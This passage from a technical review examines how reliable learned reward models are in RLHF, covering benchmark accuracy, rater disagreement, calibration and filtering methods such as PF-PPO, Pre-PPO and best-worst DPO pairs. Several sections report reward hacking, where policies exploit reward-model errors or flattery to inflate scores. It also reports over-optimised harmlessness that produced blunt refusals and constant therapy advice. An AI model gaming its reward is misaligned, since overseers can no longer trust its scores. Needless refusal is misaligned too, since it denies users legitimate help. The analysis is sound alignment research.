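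Reward models that output only a score have improved as well. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a family of these models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs. An experimental version with additional data averaged 96.0% over RM-Bench's four subjects, so it can't have scored below 84% on any of them. It also reached 93.5% on the hard comparisons, where the earlier Skywork model had averaged 46.6%. The poor results on code and maths in 2024 were therefore due to the reward models of the time, not to a permanent limit of learned rewards.

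### Accuracy against people's votes

A test of helpfulness needs people's actual preferences. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. A second part of PPE tests whether reward models prefer verified correct answers to incorrect ones, including on maths (MATH) and Python problems (MBPP-Plus). The researchers removed potentially harmful conversations from the votes, so PPE does not test safety.

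| Reward model | All votes | Votes on code prompts | Votes on maths prompts | Correct answers, MATH | Correct answers, MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 79 | 68 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 61.0 | 60.7 | 70 | 52 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 57.9 | 61.6 | 65 | 49 |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 59.8 | 61.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 31 |

The three reward models predicted votes about as accurately on code and maths prompts as on all prompts together. Their accuracy depended more on whether they were tested against votes or correct answers than on the subject. All three were better at recognising correct maths answers than at predicting votes on maths prompts, but two of the three were worse at recognising correct code than at predicting votes on code prompts.

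In the last row, always choosing the longer answer matched 59.8% of votes, slightly more than Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did. The same rule picked the correct program only 31% of the time. When voters preferred the shorter answer, Athene-RM-70B's accuracy fell to 55.8%, and the accuracy of Starling-RM-34B, another reward model, fell from 62.9% to 39.2%. Measuring accuracy against votes therefore can't reveal a bias that voters share with the reward model.

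The experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model has since reached 79.8% on the votes and 87.2% on verified correctness. The two percentages have different maximums, so the gap between them isn't good evidence that helpfulness rewards are noisier.

### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If 70% of raters prefer response A, a reward model that always picks A will match 70% of single votes, and no model can do better. Over a whole benchmark, the highest possible accuracy is the average share of raters in the majority. For example, it is 75% if half the pairs split 90 to 10 and the other half split 60 to 40.

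Below the ceiling, measured accuracy understates how often a reward model sides with the majority. Suppose every pair splits 70 to 30, and the model picks the majority's choice on a share a of the pairs, regardless of who cast the recorded vote. Then

measured accuracy = 0.7 × a + 0.3 × (1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4 × a

If people split 70 to 30 on every pair, Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% accuracy would mean that it matched the majority preference on about 91% of pairs. If they split 80 to 20, it would mean only 78%. When the right answer is known, 66.6% accuracy means that the model is wrong on a third of the pairs.

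Each PPE pair has only one vote, so we don't know how a larger group of voters would split. But a later model's score of 79.8% implies that the majority would average at least about 80% of the votes, unless some of the test votes leaked into the model's training data, a risk that Frick and colleagues acknowledge for their benchmark. So 78% is the more realistic estimate for Athene-RM-70B. Disagreement between voters explains part of its shortfall on human votes, but probably not most of it.

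The ceiling on a reward model's measured accuracy also depends on how many people judge each pair. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the majority of a three-person panel will prefer A 78% of the time, and the majority of a nine-person panel 90%. The same reward model can therefore seem more accurate on a dataset with larger panels.

A reward model can agree with raters more often than they agree with each other. If 70% of raters prefer one response, two random raters agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that picks the majority's choice matches 70% of votes. Bai and colleagues' researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which would allow a model to reach up to about 75% accuracy if both groups held the same mix of views. That helps explain how their reward model could reach 74%.

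Rewards with modest accuracy can still improve a policy. Frick and colleagues trained nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different reward model, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reinforcement learning step. For each prompt, the reward model scored 16 responses, and the top one was paired with another drawn at random by rank. Chatbot Arena users then compared the resulting models. The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B was rated 1216, against 1178 for the original model, a difference larger than the margin of error. Four of the nine copies were rated slightly below the original. The experiment didn't test pairs chosen without the reward ranking, so it doesn't show how much the selection contributed.

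### How much people disagree

People often disagree about helpfulness. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this disagreement in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, the two datasets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used. In HelpSteer2, where raters score each response from 0 to 4, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, at least one rater found the first response more helpful and at least one other found the second more helpful on 43% of pairs.

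HelpSteer2's raters disagreed about correctness as well as matters of taste. Their correctness ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of responses. Facts may settle whether a response is correct, but a rater who doesn't know or check them can still misjudge it.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares objective and subjective questions more directly. Annotators rejudged pairs that already had carefully checked human labels. Without help from language models, people matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Language models working alone matched 75% and 63%. The extra noise on subjective questions was therefore modest for people and larger for models. The annotators had discarded pairs they couldn't decide, so both gaps may be wider on ordinary data.

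Averaging many people's ratings should remove most of the noise in single votes, but reward models can still predict the average poorly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which covers open-ended prompts, reports a rank correlation of 0.33 between reward scores and average human scores. Under the normal model from earlier, a reward model with that correlation would order about 61% of random pairs correctly. The correlation was close to zero on one subset of the most disputed examples, perhaps partly because responses that divide raters tend to have similar averages.

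People appear to agree more about safety. Wang, He and colleagues found that MultiPref's raters gave fully consistent harmlessness judgements on 87% of examples. Some of that agreement may mean little, since raters can easily agree that two harmless responses are equally harmless. Judgements of the degree of harm are less stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. Most people were more consistent than chance, but consistency varied gradually from person to person, with no separate group of careless raters to exclude.

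Reward models are also no longer clearly more accurate on safety than on helpfulness when the labels depend on judgement. The RMB benchmark uses prompts from real users and labels based on the judgement of people or language models. On this benchmark, Wang, He and colleagues' reward model ordered 80.8% of helpfulness pairs correctly, but only 74.0% of harmlessness pairs. On a version of the test with several responses per prompt, the experimental Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 86.2% on helpfulness and 86.6% on harmlessness.

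Safety rewards are therefore reliable for requests that nearly everyone would refuse or nearly everyone would help with, and much less reliable for requests where people would disagree. Helpfulness rewards are noisier than the best current maths rewards, but not clearly noisier than the learned code and maths rewards of 2024.

### A learned reward and a unit test on the same task

Comparisons between code and helpfulness often mix up two kinds of reward, unit tests and learned reward models. A unit test runs the program, so its errors come mostly from cases the tests don't cover. A learned reward model predicts how good the program is from its text. In Frick and colleagues' test on MBPP-Plus, the learned reward models picked the correct program over an incorrect one between 44% and 74% of the time.

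Zhang and Shen tested policy filtration on code with a learned reward and used unit tests only to measure the results. They trained their reward model specifically for code, so it was probably more accurate than these general-purpose ones, but it made the same kind of errors. Their results are therefore more relevant to helpfulness than if unit tests had supplied the reward. The maths results of Zhou and colleagues, and of Zhang and colleagues with the oracle, are less relevant because a program checked the answers.

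## Are the highest and lowest scores reliable when people are the standard?

Marking every answer right or wrong produces part of the pattern behind policy filtration. In the HumanEval plot, chance alone made a group's pass rate vary more near 50% than near 100%. In general, if each of n answers is correct with probability p, their pass rate has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This makes low rewards look reliable only if low-scoring answers nearly always fail. The fine-tuned model solved 74% of the HumanEval problems, so many of its low-scoring answers may have been correct. If 40% of them were correct, the pass rate of a group of 50 would vary by 0.07, as much as it does for answers with middling scores.

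When the actual score is a panel's mean rating, two other quantities replace p(1 − p). One is T, the variance in true quality among the responses in a group. The other is D, the variance among different people's ratings of the same response. If k people rate each of n responses, the group's mean rating has a standard deviation of

√((T + D/k)/n)

On a five-point scale with n = 50, T = 0.25 and D = 1, this is 0.11 points with three raters per response and 0.08 with 25. The formula does not make middle scores noisier than the highest and lowest scores.

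The ends of the scale do limit how much ratings can vary. Ratings between 1 and 5 with a mean of m have a variance of at most (m − 1)(5 − m), which is 4 when the mean is 3 and 1.75 when it is 4.5. Right-or-wrong scores always have the maximum variance for their mean, p(1 − p), where p is the fraction that are right, but the variance of ratings can be far below the maximum. If everyone gives the short reply about the sister 3 out of 5, its middling score is reliable. The therapist reply has the same mean if half the raters give it 5 and half give it 1, but a new panel could easily produce a different mean.

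*Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, which is enough to study this. When it removed responses with unusually high or low average ratings, reward scores correlated much less with the ratings. That fits the idea that rewards are most informative at the extremes, but narrowing the range of ratings also lowers a correlation by itself. For example, if the removal cut the spread of ratings by 30%, a correlation of 0.33 would fall to about 0.24 from this effect alone.

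### Score gaps and score levels in Anthropic's 2022 study

Most preference data records choices between two responses, so the right-or-wrong effect returns. When two responses have equal rewards, people should split about evenly, and when one scores three points higher, about 95% should prefer it. Accuracy will therefore be lowest and most variable when the gap is narrow, however good the reward model is. Calibration is a more useful test because it measures whether people prefer the higher-scoring response as often as the gap predicts.

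Bai and colleagues ran this test on their helpfulness and harmlessness data. They grouped held-out pairs by the gap in reward and compared accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. The accuracy of reward models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the prediction. Models trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, meaning they were right a little more often than predicted. So on familiar kinds of responses, crowdworkers were likely to agree with a model's ranking when the gap was wide.

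Some wide score gaps were wrong on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In one comparison, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The worse response is a confident explanation with subtle errors, yet the reward models scored it much higher. Researchers had written both responses by hand, and the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may explain the mistake. The example still shows that a wide gap can be wrong when one response looks more thorough.

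The results were less encouraging for score levels. Bai and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three reasons:

- Telling two sophisticated responses apart may take more ability.
- The training data contained few very good responses to learn from.
- Two high-scoring responses usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to order.

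The last reason could cause a large drop in accuracy by itself. In the normal model used earlier, with a correlation of 0.7 between reward and quality, the reward orders 75% of random pairs correctly. When both rewards in a pair are at least one standard deviation above average, the mean gap between them shrinks from 1.13 to 0.48 standard deviations, and accuracy falls to 62%. This happens even though the errors in this model are the same size at every level of reward, so lower accuracy among high-scoring pairs is weak evidence that high scores contain more error.

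An experiment by Bai and colleagues gives better evidence. They split their comparisons into two halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained policies on one reward model and checked the results with the other. The two models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher average scores than the held-out one, which suggests the policies were exploiting errors specific to that model. Larger reward models were more robust. Both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so a preference they shared, such as the one for dead links, could raise both scores. The gap between the scores therefore probably understates how far they had drifted from quality.

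Bai and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The policy improved significantly, but by less than its rewards predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the crowdworkers' conversations differed from the prompts used to calculate the reward. When the researchers ignored the size of the reward gaps and counted only which response the reward model scored higher, the prediction hardly changed. Selecting by rank, as policy filtration does, therefore probably wouldn't fix the problem.

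### Harmlessness reached the top of its range first

In an early version of the project, the policy's harmlessness scores rose into the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the typical range. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness, and they blame this for how constantly the policy recommended therapy.

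The way Bai and colleagues collected the data made this more likely. Crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from there. The reward model's training data therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but few good responses to difficult requests, and a plain "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Bai and colleagues wanted the policy to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, as a hostage negotiator might, but the data contained almost no examples of this. They reduced the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

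Low harmlessness scores seem to have been more informative than high ones. When the researchers scored a separate set of adversarial conversations, responses that annotators had marked as harmful received significantly lower rewards than the others. Low scores could therefore identify many bad replies, but the highest scores didn't distinguish a thoughtful reply from a blunt refusal. For the user who has fallen out with a sister, an insulting reply would probably rank last for good reason, but the therapist reply could rank first merely because it is cautious.

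Supporters of filtering can cite this study's finding that crowdworkers usually agreed with the reward model when the gap between scores was wide, and critics can cite its finding that the reward became less trustworthy as policies reached high scores. The two findings apply to different stages of training. Early on, the policy's responses resemble the ones people compared, so the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group are likely to be in the right order. Later, all the responses score highly and many are unlike anything in the comparison data, so their order is less certain.

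New comparisons can extend the range over which the scores are reliable. Bai and colleagues retrained their reward models and policies about once a week on choices between responses from the latest policies. To check that the benefit didn't come just from more data, they trained two policies on the same number of comparisons. Crowdworkers preferred the policy whose data included responses from newer models.

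### Why errors at the top matter more

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why errors in the highest scores do the most damage. It starts from the e^(r/β) weighting that the best policy under a KL penalty gives each response. Suppose we rank responses by reward from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest) and use the rank u as the reward. If Q(u) is the true quality of the response at rank u, also on a scale from 0 to 1, the trained policy's average quality is

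∫₀¹ Q(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

The factor e^(u/β) determines the weight of each rank. With a strong penalty of β = 1, the top tenth of responses gets 15% of the total weight and the bottom tenth gets 6%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.2, the top tenth gets 40% and the bottom tenth 0.4%. Errors among the best responses therefore do more harm as the policy moves further from its starting point.

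The paper calculates what happens when a reward reverses the order of part of the range. If the reward reverses the order at the top, the policy can look acceptable after a little training, but its win rate then collapses. If the reward orders the top 10% correctly and misgrades the rest, the policy still comes close to the best possible result after moderate training. The calculation assumes that quality alone determines the reward, which rules out random error. It also describes the best policy under the penalty, not PPO's updates.

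The same researchers tested the idea with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good response. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt and refined it by looking for differences between two responses. For medical prompts, a policy trained with rubrics refined on a pair of good responses beat a reference model 22.4% of the time. Refining on a pair of better responses raised this to 26.5%, and with four varied pairs of them, it rose to 34.4%. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the policies met GPT-4.1's standard, not a human one.

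Zhang and Shen's best-worst filter gives the highest- and lowest-ranked samples equal weight. If *Chasing the Tail* is right, accurate scores matter much more at the top than at the bottom. Bai and colleagues' results suggest that, on preference-based tasks, the top scores are also the ones that become unreliable as training proceeds.

### Training on the lowest-scoring prompts

A ByteDance team that included Wei Shen, one of the two researchers who introduced policy filtration, responded to unreliable high scores by avoiding them. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the team added five million prompts to an existing set of one million and found no improvement. Performance peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

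Their reward model compares each response with a reference and scores it from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the two are equally good. On reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. On other tasks, such as creative writing, it is the response that a Bradley-Terry reward model scores highest among several from the SFT policy. For about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's responses scored above 0.5, meaning better than the references. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores, although they don't give counts.

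Shen, Liu and colleagues then introduced Pre-PPO, which keeps only the new prompts with the lowest scores. It first normalises the scores within each subject, because they differ between subjects. The researchers used a model of about 25 billion parameters to select the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, and added these to the original million prompts. The table shows the results of training a model of about 150 billion parameters on this combined set. The baseline used only the original prompts.

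| Task | Baseline | With Pre-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 29.5 | 31.3 | +1.8 |
| Instruction following | 36.3 | 35.9 | −0.4 |
| Science and maths | 28.0 | 30.8 | +2.8 |
| Coding | 48.5 | 49.5 | +1.0 |
| Language processing | 29.5 | 32.3 | +2.8 |
| Knowledge | 45.6 | 45.7 | +0.1 |
| Understanding context | 36.8 | 36.1 | −0.7 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 35.0 | 37.9 | +2.9 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 35.1 | +1.1 |

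The changes here are the differences between the two scores. The gains the paper prints for science and maths (+2.5), language processing (+1.8) and knowledge (+1.1) don't match its own scores.

Pre-PPO also used more prompts than the baseline, but the extra data probably doesn't explain the gain. On the smaller model, adding all five million prompts left the overall score unchanged at 37.7, and keeping 20% or 50% of them did worse than keeping 10%. The researchers didn't compare Pre-PPO with a random 10% of the prompts, which would have isolated the effect of choosing prompts with low scores.

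The evidence for preference-based tasks is weaker. The comparison above has no category for creative writing, and the score for instruction following fell slightly. Human evaluators did rate creative writing, but the policy they rated combined Pre-PPO with an early emphasis on maths and code. The creative writing score rose from 52.1 to 54.6 (p = 0.09), so the gain could plausibly be chance. The overall score rose from 64.4 to 67.6 (p = 0.01).

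High scores stayed useful longest when the reward could be based on a correct answer. On tasks scored by a program, for example by running code, test results improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model was given a known correct answer, test results improved until about step 2,800. Where the reward model was given only a reference chosen by another reward model, test results improved until about step 2,100 and then fell.

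When the reward model had no correct answer to check against, it also scored responses further apart the more their wording differed, and gave similarly worded responses nearly the same score. This wasn't true of the program checks, or of the reward model when it had a correct answer. A wide score gap between two creative responses may therefore partly reflect how different their wording is.

### High-scoring prompts and high-ranking responses

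Pre-PPO compares prompts, whereas policy filtration ranks responses to the same prompt. Evidence that high-scoring prompts are prone to reward hacking therefore doesn't prove that the top-ranked response to a given prompt is unreliable.

Suppose all five replies about the sister end with flattery that adds two points to each score. The average also rises by two points, so Pre-PPO might drop the prompt. The ranking doesn't change, so a best-worst filter would still choose the same two replies. Now suppose only the therapist reply contains flattery. The average rises by just 0.4 points, so Pre-PPO might keep the prompt, but the flattery could move the therapist reply from third place to first. Ranking within a prompt removes errors common to all its responses, but not errors that affect only some of them.

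*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removes differences in reward scale between prompts by replacing each response's reward with the share of the starting model's responses to the same prompt that score lower. A response that scores higher than 80 out of 100 gets 0.8, whether the original scores were high or low, close together or far apart. The paper calls this "reward calibration", but it uses no human judgements and so doesn't test whether people agree with the ranking.

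Balashankar and colleagues report that the conversion reduced reward hacking and improved win rates on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, according to a separate judge. This suggests that some of the harm from high scores comes from their size rather than from how they rank the responses. The conversion also caps the reward once a response beats everything the starting model wrote, which reduces the incentive to keep exploiting the reward model. The usual best-random and best-worst filters don't cap the reward, because PPO still trains on the original rewards of the responses they select.

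### Newer evidence on confidence

Recent reward models also tend to be more accurate when the gap between two scores is wide. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, trained one on 186,000 responses from real chatbot conversations, using each user's next message as a sign of how satisfied they were. The model scores responses from 1 to 4, and they tested it on the RM-Bench comparisons in which both responses have the same style. It was 87% accurate on pairs with a gap above 0.2, which made up roughly half the total. The two versions of the model averaged 77.0% and 78.4% over all the pairs, so accuracy on the other half must have been about 67% to 70%.

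They also measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. After they fitted a curve to convert gaps into probabilities, the error was 2.8%, compared with 8.8% for an older reward model. The test used prepared pairs, not responses from a policy that had trained on the reward, so it supports the idea that wide gaps are reliable early in training but provides little evidence about later stages.

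Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, looked for differences between subjects. On RewardBench 2, a reward model scores four responses, and they convert the scores into probabilities that each response is the best:

P(response i is best) = e^(rᵢ) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

For example, if four responses score 2, 0, 0 and 0, the first is given a 71% probability of being the best. If the model is calibrated, the first response should be the best in 71% of such cases. Thies and colleagues ranked reward models by overall calibration error and compared this ranking with the models' accuracy in each subject. Better-calibrated models were also more accurate. The link was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for maths and following precise instructions.

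Thies and colleagues suggest that quality changes more gradually on safety than on maths, so a model's confidence can track it. In maths, a single slip can make an answer wrong while leaving most of the text unchanged. If they are right, a learned reward model's extreme scores might be more trustworthy on safety than on maths, which would be a reason to extend policy filtration to safety. But they used one calibration figure for each model across all subjects. Their result therefore shows which subjects the well-calibrated models are good at. It doesn't show whether a given level of confidence is more reliable on safety than on maths.

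*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that a reward model's scores for right and wrong answers to school maths problems overlapped substantially. To build a clean test set, the researchers had to discard pairs in which the correct answer didn't score at least two points higher. But maths isn't a weak area for every reward model. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models predicted which response people preferred, excluding ties. Both did best on maths, at 87.5% and 70.8%. The better of the two was about equally accurate on code (73.9%) and general prompts (74.2%).

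Safety scores can also depend on very few labels. Users often react angrily when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, so Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of their data, that had marked justified refusals as bad because of such reactions. The smaller version of their reward model preferred the refusal on 90.4% of harmful requests with the corrections and 28.5% without them. However, the corrections lowered its accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 97.0% to 72.0%. A best-worst filter using the uncorrected reward would often have treated a justified refusal as the worst response and a harmful answer as the best.

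## What happened when filtering was tried beyond code and maths

Pre-PPO selects prompts, so its results don't show whether choosing responses by rank helps on other kinds of task. Zhang and colleagues tested this near the end of their paper, although their abstract mentions only code and maths. They compared PF-PPO with PPO-S, which generates one response per prompt, on eight kinds of task. They trained a single policy on all eight, and both the policy and the reward model started from a model called Doubao-25k. Each task had its own question set and verifier to judge whether answers were correct.

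### Eight tasks with a verifier

PF-PPO scored higher than PPO-S on six of the eight tasks. The paper gives no standard errors, but we can estimate them from the accuracies and the number of questions if we treat the two policies' results as independent.

| Task | Questions | PF-PPO accuracy (%) | Gain over PPO-S | Standard error of gain | Gain, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 1,203 | 48.9 | +2.3 | 2.0 | +2.8 |
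| Maths | 1,759 | 69.7 | +1.1 | 1.6 | +2.3 |
| Code | 3,933 | 55.8 | −0.2 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Science and engineering | 4,466 | 54.7 | −0.1 | 1.1 | +0.1 |
| Complex tasks | 2,990 | 9.5 | +1.0 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| Instruction following | 1,525 | 49.6 | +1.7 | 1.8 | +1.8 |
| Knowledge | 775 | 47.3 | +1.9 | 2.5 | +1.8 |
| Language understanding | 680 | 63.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | +3.8 |

Zhang and colleagues treat any change above 0.5 points as statistically significant, which would make all six gains significant. That threshold is too low. A gain normally has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, and none of these reaches 1.5 times. Pooling all 17,331 questions would give a standard error of roughly 0.5 points, but PF-PPO's pooled lead is only about 0.7 points, or 116 questions, which could plausibly be chance.

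A paired test would be more sensitive because both policies answered the same questions, so it can exclude those that both got right or both got wrong. On instruction following, PF-PPO's lead of 1.7 points is about 26 questions. That gain would be significant if the policies differed on 10% of the questions, which would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to 0.8 points, but not if they differed on 20%, which would reduce it only to 1.1. The paper doesn't report how often they differed. Pairing probably wouldn't make a 0.5-point threshold reliable, since a gain that small would be significant only if the policies differed on about 1% of the questions. A paired test also doesn't account for variation between training runs.

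As in the earlier maths experiments, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because only PF-PPO generates several responses per prompt. On the code benchmarks, generating several responses added up to 4.6 points by itself. The single-attempt gains here are at most 2.3 points, so generating several responses could account for all of them.

Filtering didn't improve results on code here, although best-random filtering had beaten PPO-S by 4.8 points on HumanEval and 7.8 on LeetCode in the earlier tests. The two sets of tests used different models, training data and questions, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. On six of the eight tasks, PF-PPO's lead was larger with five attempts than with one. This is reassuring, because extra attempts should have helped PF-PPO less if filtering had made it repeat the same few answers.

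Instruction following is the closest of the eight tasks to helpfulness, but it captures only part of what makes a reply helpful. A verifier can check whether a reply to the user who has fallen out with a sister stays under 200 words, but not whether the advice is good. None of the eight tasks measured helpfulness or safety as people would judge them.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness prompts

Zhou and colleagues ran the most direct test of the conjecture, on HH-RLHF itself. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 base models on the dataset, then trained them with GRPO on about 17,000 prompts, using the learned reward model ArmoRM. Every method, including unfiltered GRPO, generated eight responses per prompt, so differences in the results can't be due to some methods generating more responses.

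Another language model, Qwen-MAX, compared pairs of responses in both orders and gave each response a score from 0 to 1. The table shows the average scores on the helpful and harmless parts of the test set. "Maximum variance" is the selection rule of Xu and colleagues.

| Method | 1.7B, helpful | 1.7B, harmless | 4B, helpful | 4B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT policy | 0.375 | 0.486 | 0.396 | 0.499 |
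| GRPO, no filter | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.856 | 0.878 |
| Best-random | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.907 |
| Best-worst | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.846 | 0.886 |
| Maximum variance | 0.807 | 0.861 | 0.840 | 0.879 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

Averaged over the helpful and harmless parts, best-random filtering raised the score by 0.020 on the smaller model and 0.010 on the larger one. Best-worst changed it by less than 0.005 on either. With best-random, the smaller model improved mostly on helpful prompts, while the larger one improved on harmless prompts and got worse on helpful ones. Across the three rank- or variance-based filters and both models, scores on harmless prompts rose in five of six cases, but scores on helpful prompts rose in only two. This might mean filtering works better for safety than for helpfulness, but several of the differences are below 0.01 and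 the researchers didn't repeat the filtered runs.

The harmless column reflects helpfulness as well as safety, because Qwen-MAX was instructed to compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness together on both parts of the test set. Qwen-MAX also comes from the same family of models as the policies, and may share some of ArmoRM's preferences.

Best-random's lead fits the noise view reasonably well. On the smaller model, best-random finished with a slightly lower ArmoRM reward than unfiltered GRPO (0.0832 against 0.0839) but a higher judge score. If filtering had made the policy exploit the reward model faster, we would expect a higher reward and a lower judge score. The results fit the contrast view less well, because maximum-variance selection scored below unfiltered GRPO on average for both models.

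The filters did not protect against errors that Zhou and colleagues added deliberately. For a fraction of the responses, they replaced below-average rewards with the highest in the group and above-average rewards with the lowest. With 10% of responses corrupted, the final ArmoRM reward fell by 0.0031 without a filter, 0.0035 with best-random and 0.0042 with best-worst. These errors put the corrupted responses at the ends of the ranking, as the flipped rewards did in the maths experiment.

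Zhou and colleagues' own method, GEOALIGN, uses more than the reward to decide which responses to trust. For each pair of responses, it finds the direction from the lower-scoring one to the higher-scoring one in the language model's internal representations. Most of these directions roughly agree across a batch. GEOALIGN replaces the few responses whose directions conflict with the rest, drawing substitutes from the same prompt with best-random weights. On the smaller model, Qwen-MAX rated GEOALIGN's responses better than those of plain best-random filtering in 54% of comparisons and worse in 14%. Ranking by reward alone may therefore miss errors that a second signal can catch.

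A limited search found no trial from 2026 or earlier in which people rated the helpfulness or safety of policies trained with and without a rank filter. The closest results are the votes that Frick and colleagues collected and the creative writing ratings in the Pre-PPO study, but neither includes that comparison.

### Best and worst pairs on open-ended requests

Training on responses chosen by reward is older than policy filtration. Dong and colleagues introduced RAFT in 2023, which fine-tunes a model on the highest-scoring of several responses. Meta used a similar method, rejection sampling, for the Llama 2 chat models. Both are forms of best-of-N and discard the low-scoring responses. In Zhang and colleagues' code experiments, RAFT raised the SFT policy's score by 2.7 points on HumanEval and 2.6 on LeetCode, while PPO-S raised it by 3.9 and 10.0. The early use of best-of-N for chat therefore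 only weakly supports filters that also keep low-scoring responses.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested training on pairs of the best and worst responses to general requests. They generated responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, scored them with ArmoRM, and trained on one pair per prompt with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer to 805 questions with a reference answer. The table gives the win rates, adjusted for length, in per cent.

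| Starting model | Before DPO | Best and worst of two | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 7.5 | 10.7 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned by the researchers | 6.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 31.9 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 22.0 | 31.0 |

The best and worst of two responses are just a random pair ordered by reward, so that column is a baseline without filtering. Using the best and worst of five instead added 0.9 to 13.4 points. Both versions trained on the same number of pairs, so the gain can't come from more training data. This is good evidence that rank selection can help on open-ended requests, at least as judged by a language model. We can't tell whether the gain came from more accurate ordering or from greater contrast between the responses, because using the best and worst of five increases both.

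More extreme pairs did not keep improving the results. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate was 45.2% with five samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. With 805 questions, the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so this decline could be due to chance. But the win rates of both Mistral models also eventually declined, and that of the other Llama model fluctuated without clearly improving. Xiao and colleagues then generated 400 responses per prompt, always used the highest-scoring one as the preferred response, and varied the rejected one.

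| Reward of the rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Lowest of all | 42.0 |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1 |
| One standard deviation below | 48.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| One standard deviation above | 42.3 |
| Two standard deviations above | 28.4 |

As the bad example in a pair, a response with an average reward was therefore about as useful as one two standard deviations below the mean, and clearly more useful than the very worst. The original case for policy filtration was that middling responses should be avoided. These results suggest they do little harm when the other response in the pair is much better, which may be why best-random filtering has often matched or beaten best-worst.

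Xiao and colleagues suggest that the worst of many samples is an outlier, and that the policy overfits to such cases. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses produced the lowest training loss of the six pairings they tracked, but not the best policy. They also argue that DPO learns little from pairs with a very wide reward gap. This is less convincing, because the reward scores only determine which response DPO is trained to prefer. The size of the gap doesn't enter the loss, which depends on the policy's own probabilities. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses has an obvious fault, and learning to avoid it teaches the policy little about what makes a good reply better than an ordinary one.

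Policy filtration has mostly used small groups, which limits the problem because the worst response in a small group is less extreme. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five responses is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 400 is about 3.0 below. Even training on the pairs from 400 samples left the policy well above its starting point. The risk is mainly in scaling best-worst filtering up to hundreds of responses per prompt.

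Results differed at the top of the ranking. When Xiao and colleagues kept the worst of five responses as the rejected one and chose the preferred one from a growing pool, results improved up to 200 samples on three of the four models. The fourth, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, got slightly worse between 100 and 200. The best of 200 responses was therefore still a useful example, with no sign of the unreliability that Bai and colleagues found among high scores. But Xiao and colleagues drew all the responses from the starting model and trained once, so the policy could not learn to exploit ArmoRM over repeated rounds.

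### Choosing prompts the reward model can score

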